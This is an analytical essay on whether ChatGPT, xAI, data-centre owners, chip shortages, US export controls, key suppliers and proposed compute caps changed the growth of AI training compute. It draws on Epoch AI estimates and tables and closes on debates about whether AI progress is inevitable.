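OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If one product can speed up the whole industry, chip sales should have jumped soon afterwards, and the compute used in the largest training runs should have risen above its earlier trend. If the boom would have happened anyway, sales would have risen at about the same time without ChatGPT, and training compute would have stayed on trend.

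Chip sales, measured in computing power, grew sixfold in 2023, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI describes the 2023 growth as a surge, led by Nvidia's H100, that followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

If sales would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in 2023 as well, the surge made them 2.4 times as high as they would have been without it. At a doubling time of 9.1 months, that put chip sales about eleven and a half months ahead of where they would have been. This would be a large effect for one product. It would be several times the delay that the market formula gives for removing a buyer of OpenAI's size, because ChatGPT persuaded many others to buy.

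Better chips explain part of the surge, however. The H100 performs 3.2 times as many operations per second as its predecessor, the A100. If buyers had switched entirely from A100s to H100s during 2023, better chips would account for a factor of 3.2 and the number sold would only have doubled. Nvidia designed the H100 before anyone had seen ChatGPT. In a May 2022 essay, Gwern wrote that the chip was coming soon and that he expected Google, Facebook and others to invest heavily in chips, funding many more large models over the next two years. Sales would therefore have grown considerably in 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

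Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other chip designers, so they cover at most one year before the surge, which is too little to establish the earlier trend. Nobody knows whether the growth rate before 2022 was above or below 2.5-fold a year, so we can't tell from these figures whether ChatGPT also changed the long-run rate, or by how much.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains why supply could respond so fast. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could switch from other products to AI chips. A lot of text was also available in digital form.

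If that is right, almost any successful product could have set off the boom, so ChatGPT was replaceable in the long run. But supply was unusually elastic at the time, so new demand led to more chips instead of taking chips from other buyers. The same rise in demand today would probably add fewer chips at first, because AI already takes a much larger part of the industry's capacity.

How much later the boom would have started without ChatGPT depends on what would have set it off instead. Gwern suggests GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, or Anthropic's Claude 3, which came out in March 2024, fifteen months after ChatGPT. Because GPT-4 was also OpenAI's, the shorter delay estimates how much ChatGPT sped up the boom, while the longer one is closer to how much OpenAI did. Even fifteen months may be too short, since Anthropic might not have raised as much money for Claude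 3 without the boom.

Rivals clearly reacted to ChatGPT. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly. Gwern later added a note calling this the essay's most important mistake and comparing ChatGPT with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind and told the new group to concentrate on Gemini. According to Gwern, this ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model for many tasks including robotics. Nobody inside or outside OpenAI had expected such a response, so OpenAI did not plan its largest effect on the industry.

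The largest training runs, in contrast, stayed close to their earlier trend. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so GPT-4 is not evidence that the release had an effect. Gemini Ultra was the first very large run that Google released after ChatGPT, and Epoch AI found its compute consistent with Google's long-run trend. Since GPT-4, the largest runs appear to have grown about threefold a year, which is slower than before.

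ChatGPT had a much clearer effect on the world's stock of computing power than on the size of the largest training run. Chip sales could surge without larger runs because a single run uses so few of the world's chips.

### xAI and the first run above 10^26 FLOP

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI and Google already had years of experience with large models. The company built its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s by September 2024 and twice that by February 2025. That month xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

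Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP of training compute later than the earlier trend implied, so xAI did not raise the trend. At most, it kept the largest training run from falling further behind. At fourfold growth a year from GPT-4's level, the largest run would have passed 10^26 FLOP around the end of April 2024. At Epoch AI's rate of 4.6-fold a year, it would have done so a month earlier. Grok 3 came out ten to eleven months after those dates.

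Even without xAI's Grok 3, OpenAI might have passed the threshold with GPT-4.5, which it released in the same month. The estimate based on its probable hardware puts GPT-4.5 above the threshold, but Epoch AI's separate, lower estimate puts it below, and both estimates are uncertain.

xAI's next model had a clearer effect. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used roughly twice as much compute as the middle of the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5. The next larger run with a usable estimate is that of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. So xAI roughly doubled the known record for up to fourteen months, or for less if Anthropic's Claude Mythos was larger than Grok 4, as some informal guesses suggest. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the effect on the record ended. The threefold growth between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra would be the same if xAI had never existed, provided OpenAI would have trained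 the same models.

A rival was ready in early 2025, but there may not always be one. Epoch AI counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median is only three, though the number has been rising by about 11% a year. In many years, the record holder had just a few possible substitutes, some of them well behind.

xAI's chip purchases in 2024 may have added little at first to the number of chips in the world, because Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips to someone else. But chips are useless without power and cooling, so xAI's speed in installing them could still have increased the compute in use. If other buyers had no room for more chips, xAI put 100,000 of them to work months earlier than anyone else would have.

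Other developers can benefit from that speed too. Second Thoughts describes xAI as such a minor competitor by 2026 that it could not make use of Colossus 1, so it was handing the site to Anthropic. The site may be xAI's most lasting contribution to the growth of compute.

### The succession of largest data centres

Since August 2024 the record for the largest AI data centre has passed among five owners:

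| Date | Largest data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX (xAI) | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
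| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

The fitted trend is a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates at random to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold growth a year. SpaceX's Colossus 2 then took the record, and Epoch AI still described it as the world's largest in November 2026.

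This series allows a more direct test than the models do, because Epoch AI also estimates the capacity of sites that never held the record. We can remove one owner at a time and look up when another owner's site reached at least the same capacity. The next table shows the longest delay this causes to any of the nine records, assuming nobody else would have changed their plans.

| Owner removed | Longest delay | Record affected |
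|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | 6 months | 100,000 in September 2024 |
| Amazon | almost 4 months | 300,000 in June 2025 |
| Microsoft | 10 weeks | 370,000 in October 2025 |
| Meta | about 3 weeks | 490,000 in February 2026 and 760,000 in May 2026 |
| Google | 3 weeks | 80,000 in August 2024 |

xAI made the largest difference. Without Colossus 1, the record would have stayed at 80,000 until March 2025, when a Microsoft site used by OpenAI reached about 150,000. By June 2025 Amazon's New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 1, and the difference was gone. Capacity grew 3.5-fold a year between the first and last records in the series, and this figure stays the same if we remove SpaceX, Amazon or Microsoft, because none of them owns either site.

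Colossus 2 may matter for longer, since Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than its planned 1.1 million H100-equivalents before the second half of 2027. Without Colossus 2, the largest site from October would have been Meta's Prometheus, with about 1.0 million H100-equivalents, only about 10% fewer, if construction went to plan.

Most of these differences are too small to measure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity and within three months of the true date, so a three-week delay could easily be an error in a date. Its database covers only about 26% of the world's AI computing power, although Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few of them.

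The assumption that nobody else would have changed their plans could be wrong in either direction. If xAI hadn't bought its chips, others might have got them sooner, and the delay would be shorter than six months. If Colossus 1 pushed others to build faster, the delay would be longer. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed Colossus 1 only nine months after Colossus 1 opened. Such sites usually take longer than that to build, so Amazon had probably started before the opening. Later expansions at New Carlisle and elsewhere could still have been a response to Colossus 1.

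Removing owners from the record does not account for the effect of their customers. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle site, and Amazon might have built a smaller site, or none, without a customer that needed so many chips in one place. A developer that owns no data centres could therefore have more influence on this record than the table suggests.

The size of the largest data centre shows how much companies are able and willing to build in one place. It doesn't measure the largest training run, because companies often divide a site among several uses. For example, the chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra had a third of the capacity of the largest site in May 2026.

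### The missing comparison

Researchers usually measure the effect of an event by comparing a group that experienced it with a similar group that didn't. There is no unexposed group here, because every major AI developer could read the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and try ChatGPT in November 2022. Rivals that later built similar models might have been copying or might have been about to build them anyway, and the dates of their models fit both explanations.

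The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the conspicuous ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo systems set compute records in 2017 that other companies didn't pursue for years, so others don't always follow the company that moves first. Looking only at first movers with many followers exaggerates how much influence moving first usually has. The sample also misses less visible influence. Nvidia's engineers may have affected the growth of compute in 2023 as much as ChatGPT did, but their design decisions attracted far less attention. A company that decided not to train a large model may leave no public record of that decision.

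The three cases also overlap. Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had developed from GPT-3, with a more convenient web interface. OpenAI would probably not have released ChatGPT when it did without GPT-3, and Musk might not have found the money or the chips for Colossus 1 without the boom that followed ChatGPT. A delay to GPT-3 could have delayed both later cases, so their effects are partly effects of GPT-3.

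The hardware data also begin at about the same time as the events they might explain. Epoch AI has no sales estimates from before 2022, and it chose to start its fit for the largest data centres in August 2024, with the launch of Colossus 1. Detecting a change in a growth rate requires several years of data from before the event, so these series can't show whether ChatGPT or xAI made computing power grow faster than before, though they can show how long an advantage lasted.

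Secrecy makes these cases harder to interpret. DeepMind was training a very large language model in late 2020, when an outsider could reasonably have concluded that it had no interest in them. Developers disclose even less today. Internal plans would be better evidence than release dates. A DeepMind document from before May 2020 proposing a model as large as Gopher would strongly support the replacement view, while a proposal written that summer in response to GPT-3 would support Gwern's view.

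## Cases in which chips or computing were restricted

When one developer gives up its chips, its rivals can buy them. In a worldwide shortage or under an export ban, the affected buyers can't all make up the loss by buying from one another. Such restrictions are therefore a better test of whether anyone outside the laboratories can change how fast training compute grows.

### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

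During the pandemic, people working from home bought so many electronics that chipmakers could not keep up, while severe weather and the trade dispute between the United States and China disrupted supply. Sevilla and colleagues list the resulting chip shortage as one of four possible reasons why the compute of large-scale models doubled only about every ten months, compared with about every six months for models in general. They cite a survey that found graphics cards selling in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price in 2021. They also cite a report that Nvidia struggled to supply its A100 chip, and an analyst who said users had to queue for chips that had once sat idle. This evidence shows that chips were scarce, but it includes no example of a large training run that a developer postponed or made smaller.

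The timing also makes the chip shortage a poor explanation for the stall. By the estimates of the time, the stall came between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, which OpenAI trained before the shortage could have had much effect. The record for training compute then rose eightfold by April 2022, while chips were scarce. Compute growth for regular-scale models hardly slowed, although high prices would presumably have hurt developers with small budgets most. The shortage could still have held back the largest runs, which need thousands of chips at once.

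Sevilla and colleagues also suggest engineering difficulty, limited budgets and undisclosed models as explanations. Splitting a large model across many chips takes a specialised team. Money may also have been short. Google's T5 project may have cost $10 million in cloud computing, and OpenAI had $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, which would have capped its runs if that was its whole budget.

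A trend line can't separate these causes, because each lowers the same slope. They also interact, since a shortage raises prices and a fixed budget then buys fewer chips. Undisclosed models would flatten the line even if growth had never slowed. A moderate effect wouldn't be visible either. If the shortage had delayed every large run by six months, compute would have fallen about a third below a trend that doubles every ten months, which is less than the likely error in a single estimate. With only 16 large-scale models in the main fit, Sevilla and colleagues accept that the slowdown may be noise. Developers' chip orders and delivery dates would be better evidence than data on more models.

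### The state of American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has repeatedly changed the rules. The table draws on Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

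| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad restrictions on advanced chips for China |
| October 2023 | Rules extended to chips designed to fall just below the limits, to Middle Eastern countries, and to foreign branches of Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | Biden administration publishes a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | Trump administration announces that it will not enforce that rule |
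| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, with 25% going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department starts to judge H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | New licence rules for remote access and for five more countries; AI Diffusion Rule repealed |

Chinese companies still can't legally import Nvidia's best chips, but with a licence they can import the H200, which was about 18 months behind the best when the policy changed. Reuters reports that the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a US House committee. If all of them were H200s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s, they would match everything that China's leading chip designer, Huawei, is likely to make in 2026. But companies may not have received every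 approved chip. Deccan Chronicle reports that Chinese officials told some companies they would allow H200 purchases only in special circumstances.

The November rule closes a legal gap. Data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy American chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere if it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilization, they would perform

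750 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 100 × 86,400 × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about two-thirds of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, but nearly 400 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The rule therefore allows small training runs but is meant to block large ones. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, so inspectors have to find out what a customer runs as well as how many chips it rents.

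### China's computing under the controls

The controls on chipmaking have had their clearest effect on Huawei. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and expects Nvidia's output to be equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates that most favor Huawei.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories make enough HBM for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled is enough for about 510,000 more, and the other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times China's domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output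 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is one example of how this affects large installations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest. The next table compares the site's construction history, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), with the world record at the end of each month.

| | Horinger (H100-equivalents) | World's largest | Horinger's share |
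|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 300,000 | 6% |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 760,000 | 5% |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 7% |
| February 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 3.7 million | 4% |

The Horinger campus reached 81,000 H100-equivalents two years after a Google site set the world record at 80,000. By early 2028 it will be about three years behind the record. Huawei could still speed up construction, and an unconfirmed report suggests the campus might eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

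China's total computing power is much harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips rented abroad, and estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* started from what Chinese AI services need and got almost the same number. This agreement is limited evidence for the total, because the demand-side estimate depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use. It found a need for 558,000 H100-equivalents and multiplied by five, assuming that 20% of China's chips are running at any moment. If the share were 10% or 30%, both within the paper's range, the total would be 5.6 million or 1.9 million.

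The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a higher figure. Its study projects that China will have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report. China's access would grow 1.9-fold, while the world's stock is on course to grow about 2.6-fold. If both projections hold, China's share of the world's computing power will fall from about 9% to 6%.

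Some of this gap would exist without export controls. The software for Chinese chips is also immature, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them. DeepSeek's plans fit this prediction. According to TechNode (2026), it intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but to use them to serve customers rather than to train models. Meituan may be an exception. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the Chinese company's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

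The controls have had much less effect on the quality of Chinese models than on China's computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. If compute triples every year, it takes about two and a half years to grow 16-fold, yet the institute finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes much of the difference between these two lags to distillation.

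### Smuggled and rented chips

Customs records can be used to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 80,000 chips. That would be enough for a data centre as large as any in the world in mid-2024, though the chips may have gone to buyers scattered across China. Differences in record-keeping could explain some of the gap, and the estimate excludes smuggling through other countries.

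Renting is probably a larger source of computing power than this, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate, made before the November rule, that chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies can't legally export to China. If that is right, leading Chinese training runs depend on smuggled chips or chips in other countries, and the November rule could affect them more than any earlier restriction on China's chip imports.

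Enforcement has been slow. Reuters reports that authorities investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, for more than two years before adding it to a trade blacklist in November 2026.

### The effect on the world's largest run

These restrictions do not seem to have slowed the largest training runs, which American companies carry out. Epoch AI found a seven-month doubling time for the largest data centre, over a period that began almost two years after the controls did. Every owner of a record-holding site was American.

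In the short run, the controls may have helped American developers, who can buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China, but the possible gain is small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in a year. Those chips would make up about 9% of the computing power likely to be sold worldwide in 2026, and sending them to China would delay everyone else's purchases by about five weeks.

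The controls' effect on competition could matter more. The council argues that three million H200s would let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres and give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A Chinese company with such a site might have set a record, or pushed American companies to build faster. The controls may also lead China to build up its own chip industry sooner, which would eventually add to the world's supply. So the controls could speed up or slow the world trend, though they almost certainly reduce China's computing power.

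### Suppliers with few substitutes

An AI chip needs a design, a factory that can make it, lithography machines for the factory, and memory. These inputs can't replace one another, so the scarcest one limits the number of finished chips. One or a few companies dominate each stage, so a single one of them can significantly affect the supply of chips, even if a single AI developer can't.

If world sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold from roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, Nvidia's expected output of 23 million would be about 70% of the 2026 total. If Nvidia stopped selling and the other designers could raise their output by only a fifth at first, sales would be 64% lower than expected. That is a setback of about thirteen months at their recent growth rate, compared with between a week and a month in the market model if OpenAI stopped buying. But Nvidia doesn't own the factories,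 so competitors such as Google and AMD could take over its production slots, and the loss would shrink within a few years.

The factories and their machines are harder to replace. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's leading chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China has lost access to them, and its own chipmaking is less advanced. Epoch AI estimates that the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's main chip factory operator, fits half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor's essay, quotes an estimate that only 26% of the chips SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC.

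Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had a 9.5% share of revenue from ordinary working memory in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures Heffernan quotes, but was only beginning small-scale production of a recent type of HBM.

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang argued that China could get around these limits by connecting four or ten times as many weaker chips, since it has plenty of energy. Huawei does connect 384 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China can't make enough AI chips for this to work, because most of its large chip output goes into products such as cars and washing machines. Huawei's memory shortage supports the claim that China can't make enough AI chips.

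A company that is hard to replace can slow the growth of training compute, but it may not want to. Nvidia, for example, earns its money by selling chips. So far, governments have used these bottlenecks the most. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes AI's dependence on a very specific supply chain as an important source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain AI. A few factories are also much easier to inspect than thousands of buyers.

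### Limits on construction

US federal policy has favoured more data centres, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the president supports building them. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which makes them easier to monitor but does not limit their size.

A town or state that refuses a data centre would probably change little, because the developer can build elsewhere. Losing any one owner's sites would have delayed recent records for largest data centre by at most six months. A nationwide freeze on new data centres would affect all American developers at once, but it would not limit the largest training run immediately. GPT-6 Astra's chips had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million. At threefold growth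 a year, the largest run would take about 16 months to fill a site of that size. Developers could then replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings, or build abroad. A freeze would therefore have to last several years and cover many countries to change the trend much.

### Proposals to limit training compute

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Proposals to limit computing itself go further, but none of those described here is law.

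John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed in December 2025 to cap China's total AI computing at 10% of American capacity. China was probably already above that limit by ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it would be at about 6% by the Institute for Progress's 16-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese training compute. The cap's effect on China would depend on which measure the government used, but it would not limit American developers' growth under either one.

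Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow American developers as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits to the rate of AI progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He stressed that this would not mean halting model training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

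*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a more detailed scheme that regulates how companies divide their computing rather than the size of a run. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving only 5% for improving their models. The group assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing spent directly on them. Outside auditors with access to the companies would check the shares. The publication requirement would discourage companies from using the safety share for capabilities research, because their rivals would get the results.

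For comparison, Anthropic put at least 66% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 into training, research and internal use. A fall from 66% to between 5% and 10% would reduce this research computing by a factor of 7 to 13. If the company's total computing grew fourfold a year, its research computing would take 16 to 22 months to recover. A fixed percentage would therefore lower the level of research computing once but leave its later growth rate unchanged, although the delay would be far longer than any single developer's departure would cause. To change the growth rate, the government would have to keep tightening the percentage or limit the total.

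A limit in one country also gives developers elsewhere time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. An American slowdown could therefore gain about a year, while an international one could gain several years or even decades. Amodei wants to keep export controls partly because a larger lead would give American companies more room to slow down. Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough, so demanding a larger lead first could postpone a slowdown forever. Agreement between the two governments looked unlikely when Amodei made his proposal. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected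 a slowdown and Beijing called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

### Whether a cap would only store up growth

Even a worldwide cap might change the trend only briefly. If developers keep buying chips while the cap holds, they could use them all as soon as it ends. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause very rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed.

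If a cap froze the largest run for two years while the world's stock of computing power grew threefold a year, developers could then use nine times as much compute for a run without taking a larger share of the world's chips. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the effective increase would be 81-fold. That is an upper estimate, because researchers need compute to test new methods and would find fewer of them under a cap. Developers could also generate training data in advance. GPT-6 Astra took three to four months to train, so a jump that would otherwise be spread over two years could arrive within months.

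Such a jump would only return compute to the old trend line. People would still have gained two years with weaker models, and Amodei argues that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The danger is that people would then have much less time to adapt to each improvement.

Chip purchases might also slow under a cap, since companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy. Factories would then expand more slowly, and part of the delay would be permanent. The AI Futures Project's scheme weakens this effect because it is designed to let companies keep earning money from customers, which makes the limits easier to accept but also pays for more chips. For an international agreement, the group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the stored-up capacity. Ending the cap gradually would also spread out the jump, if the agreement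 lasted until its planned end.

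## What developers and their critics say about their influence

No AI developer has published internal plans showing what it would have done without its rivals. Public statements are weaker evidence, because they show only what executives believe or want others to believe. A company that wants to keep building also benefits if people think AI cannot be stopped, while a critic who wants it to stop benefits if people think the company's choices matter. Statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more weight, as do actions that cost money.

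### "The future of AI is already written"

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all jobs, make the boldest version of the claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream that still reaches the valley floor when people build barriers in its way.

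Barnett and colleagues first argue that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such multiple discoveries the normal pattern in science, and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues infer that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist.

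The second, economic argument is that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else provides, because those who refuse it fall behind. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues say many countries were able to restrict nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it. They accept that human cloning has been a real exception so far, but say it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage.

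Besiroglu co-wrote the 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues that found a doubling time of 5.7 months, so he knows the data on training compute well. Fortune reported that all three of Mechanize's founders came from Epoch AI. But measurements of how fast compute grew can't show how fast it would have grown under other circumstances. Mechanize also has a direct interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends with a job advertisement that reads, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?"

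### Whether an inevitable invention arrives on time

That advertisement makes sense only if engineers can change when a technology arrives. Barnett and colleagues accept this, writing that delay may be possible and that the real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. But they claim that nobody can prevent the technology for good.

The effect on the growth of training compute, however, depends on timing. Even if someone else would have done the same thing, they might have done it later, and a gap that looks short in the history of technology matters a lot when growth is exponential. The table shows how much the largest training run grows during gaps of different lengths. The example of logarithms comes from the writer Kevin Kelly's list of simultaneous inventions in *Progression of the Inevitable*.

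| Gap | Example | Growth at 3× a year | Growth at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | First runs of the two jet engines | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 2 years | From enough compute for GPT-4 to its training | 9× | 25× |
| 3 years | Two independent inventions of logarithms | 27× | 125× |
| 5 years | Upper limit for the American encryption controls | 243× | 3,125× |

The two-year gap is Barnett and colleagues' own example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They consider this fast. But OpenAI was the first to train such a model, so without OpenAI the gap would have been longer unless another developer had trained one just as soon. Google announced Gemini Ultra, which used more compute than GPT-4, nine months after GPT-4's release. By then, Google had reorganised its research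 in response to ChatGPT.

Lists of simultaneous inventions also make the usual gap between first and second inventors look shorter than it is, because the second inventor is independent only if they haven't heard of the first. If news takes two years to spread, hardly any independent pair can be more than two years apart, however long the second inventor would have taken alone. Merton's supporters can reply that many single discoveries would have been made more than once if rivals hadn't stopped work on hearing the news. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how close the rivals were. In AI, news spreads within hours, so independent repetition is almost impossible to observe.

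Some people who believe technologies are inevitable still agree that their timing can vary. *Human agency at stake*, a response to the debate about Mechanize, accepts that automation is coming but argues that circumstances determine how long any delay lasts. One of its examples is a submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620, well over a century before anyone used one in combat. *Are technologies inevitable*, an essay from 2022, similarly argues that policy can do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major types probably appear eventually.

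### Drago's reply

Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can also change which technologies come first. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy that nobody matched for well over a thousand years. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it became cheaper as manufacturers produced more of it.

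The ancient cases show that societies can leave a useful technology unused for centuries. They are less informative about AI companies, which compete for the same customers and can read about one another's products. Renewable energy is a better comparison. Early spending on it lowered later costs, so that spending could have made its use grow faster as well as start sooner. But this took many governments and manufacturers several decades, so they influenced growth jointly.

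Drago's most relevant example is AI itself. Google published the transformer design when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that these choices brought general intelligence decades closer, and notes that experts' forecasts of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020. This overstates the evidence, because forecasts also shorten when experts find the problem easier than they had thought. The rough estimate was that ChatGPT brought chip sales forward by less than a year.

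The reply also cites Meta's behaviour as evidence. Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly offered half a billion more. A company that thought it could easily replace that person would not have offered so much. However, the offer reflects what the researcher was worth to Meta, and Meta's gain would partly have been another employer's loss, so the effect on the whole field could be much smaller.

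Like Mechanize, Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is recruiting. It builds AI meant to help individuals compete with automated systems, so it needs engineers to believe they can steer the technology.

### Why the laboratories say they build

The leading laboratories rarely claim that their choices don't matter, and more often argue that they must be at the frontier to influence it. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal effectively with AI's impact on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building human-level AI before it did.

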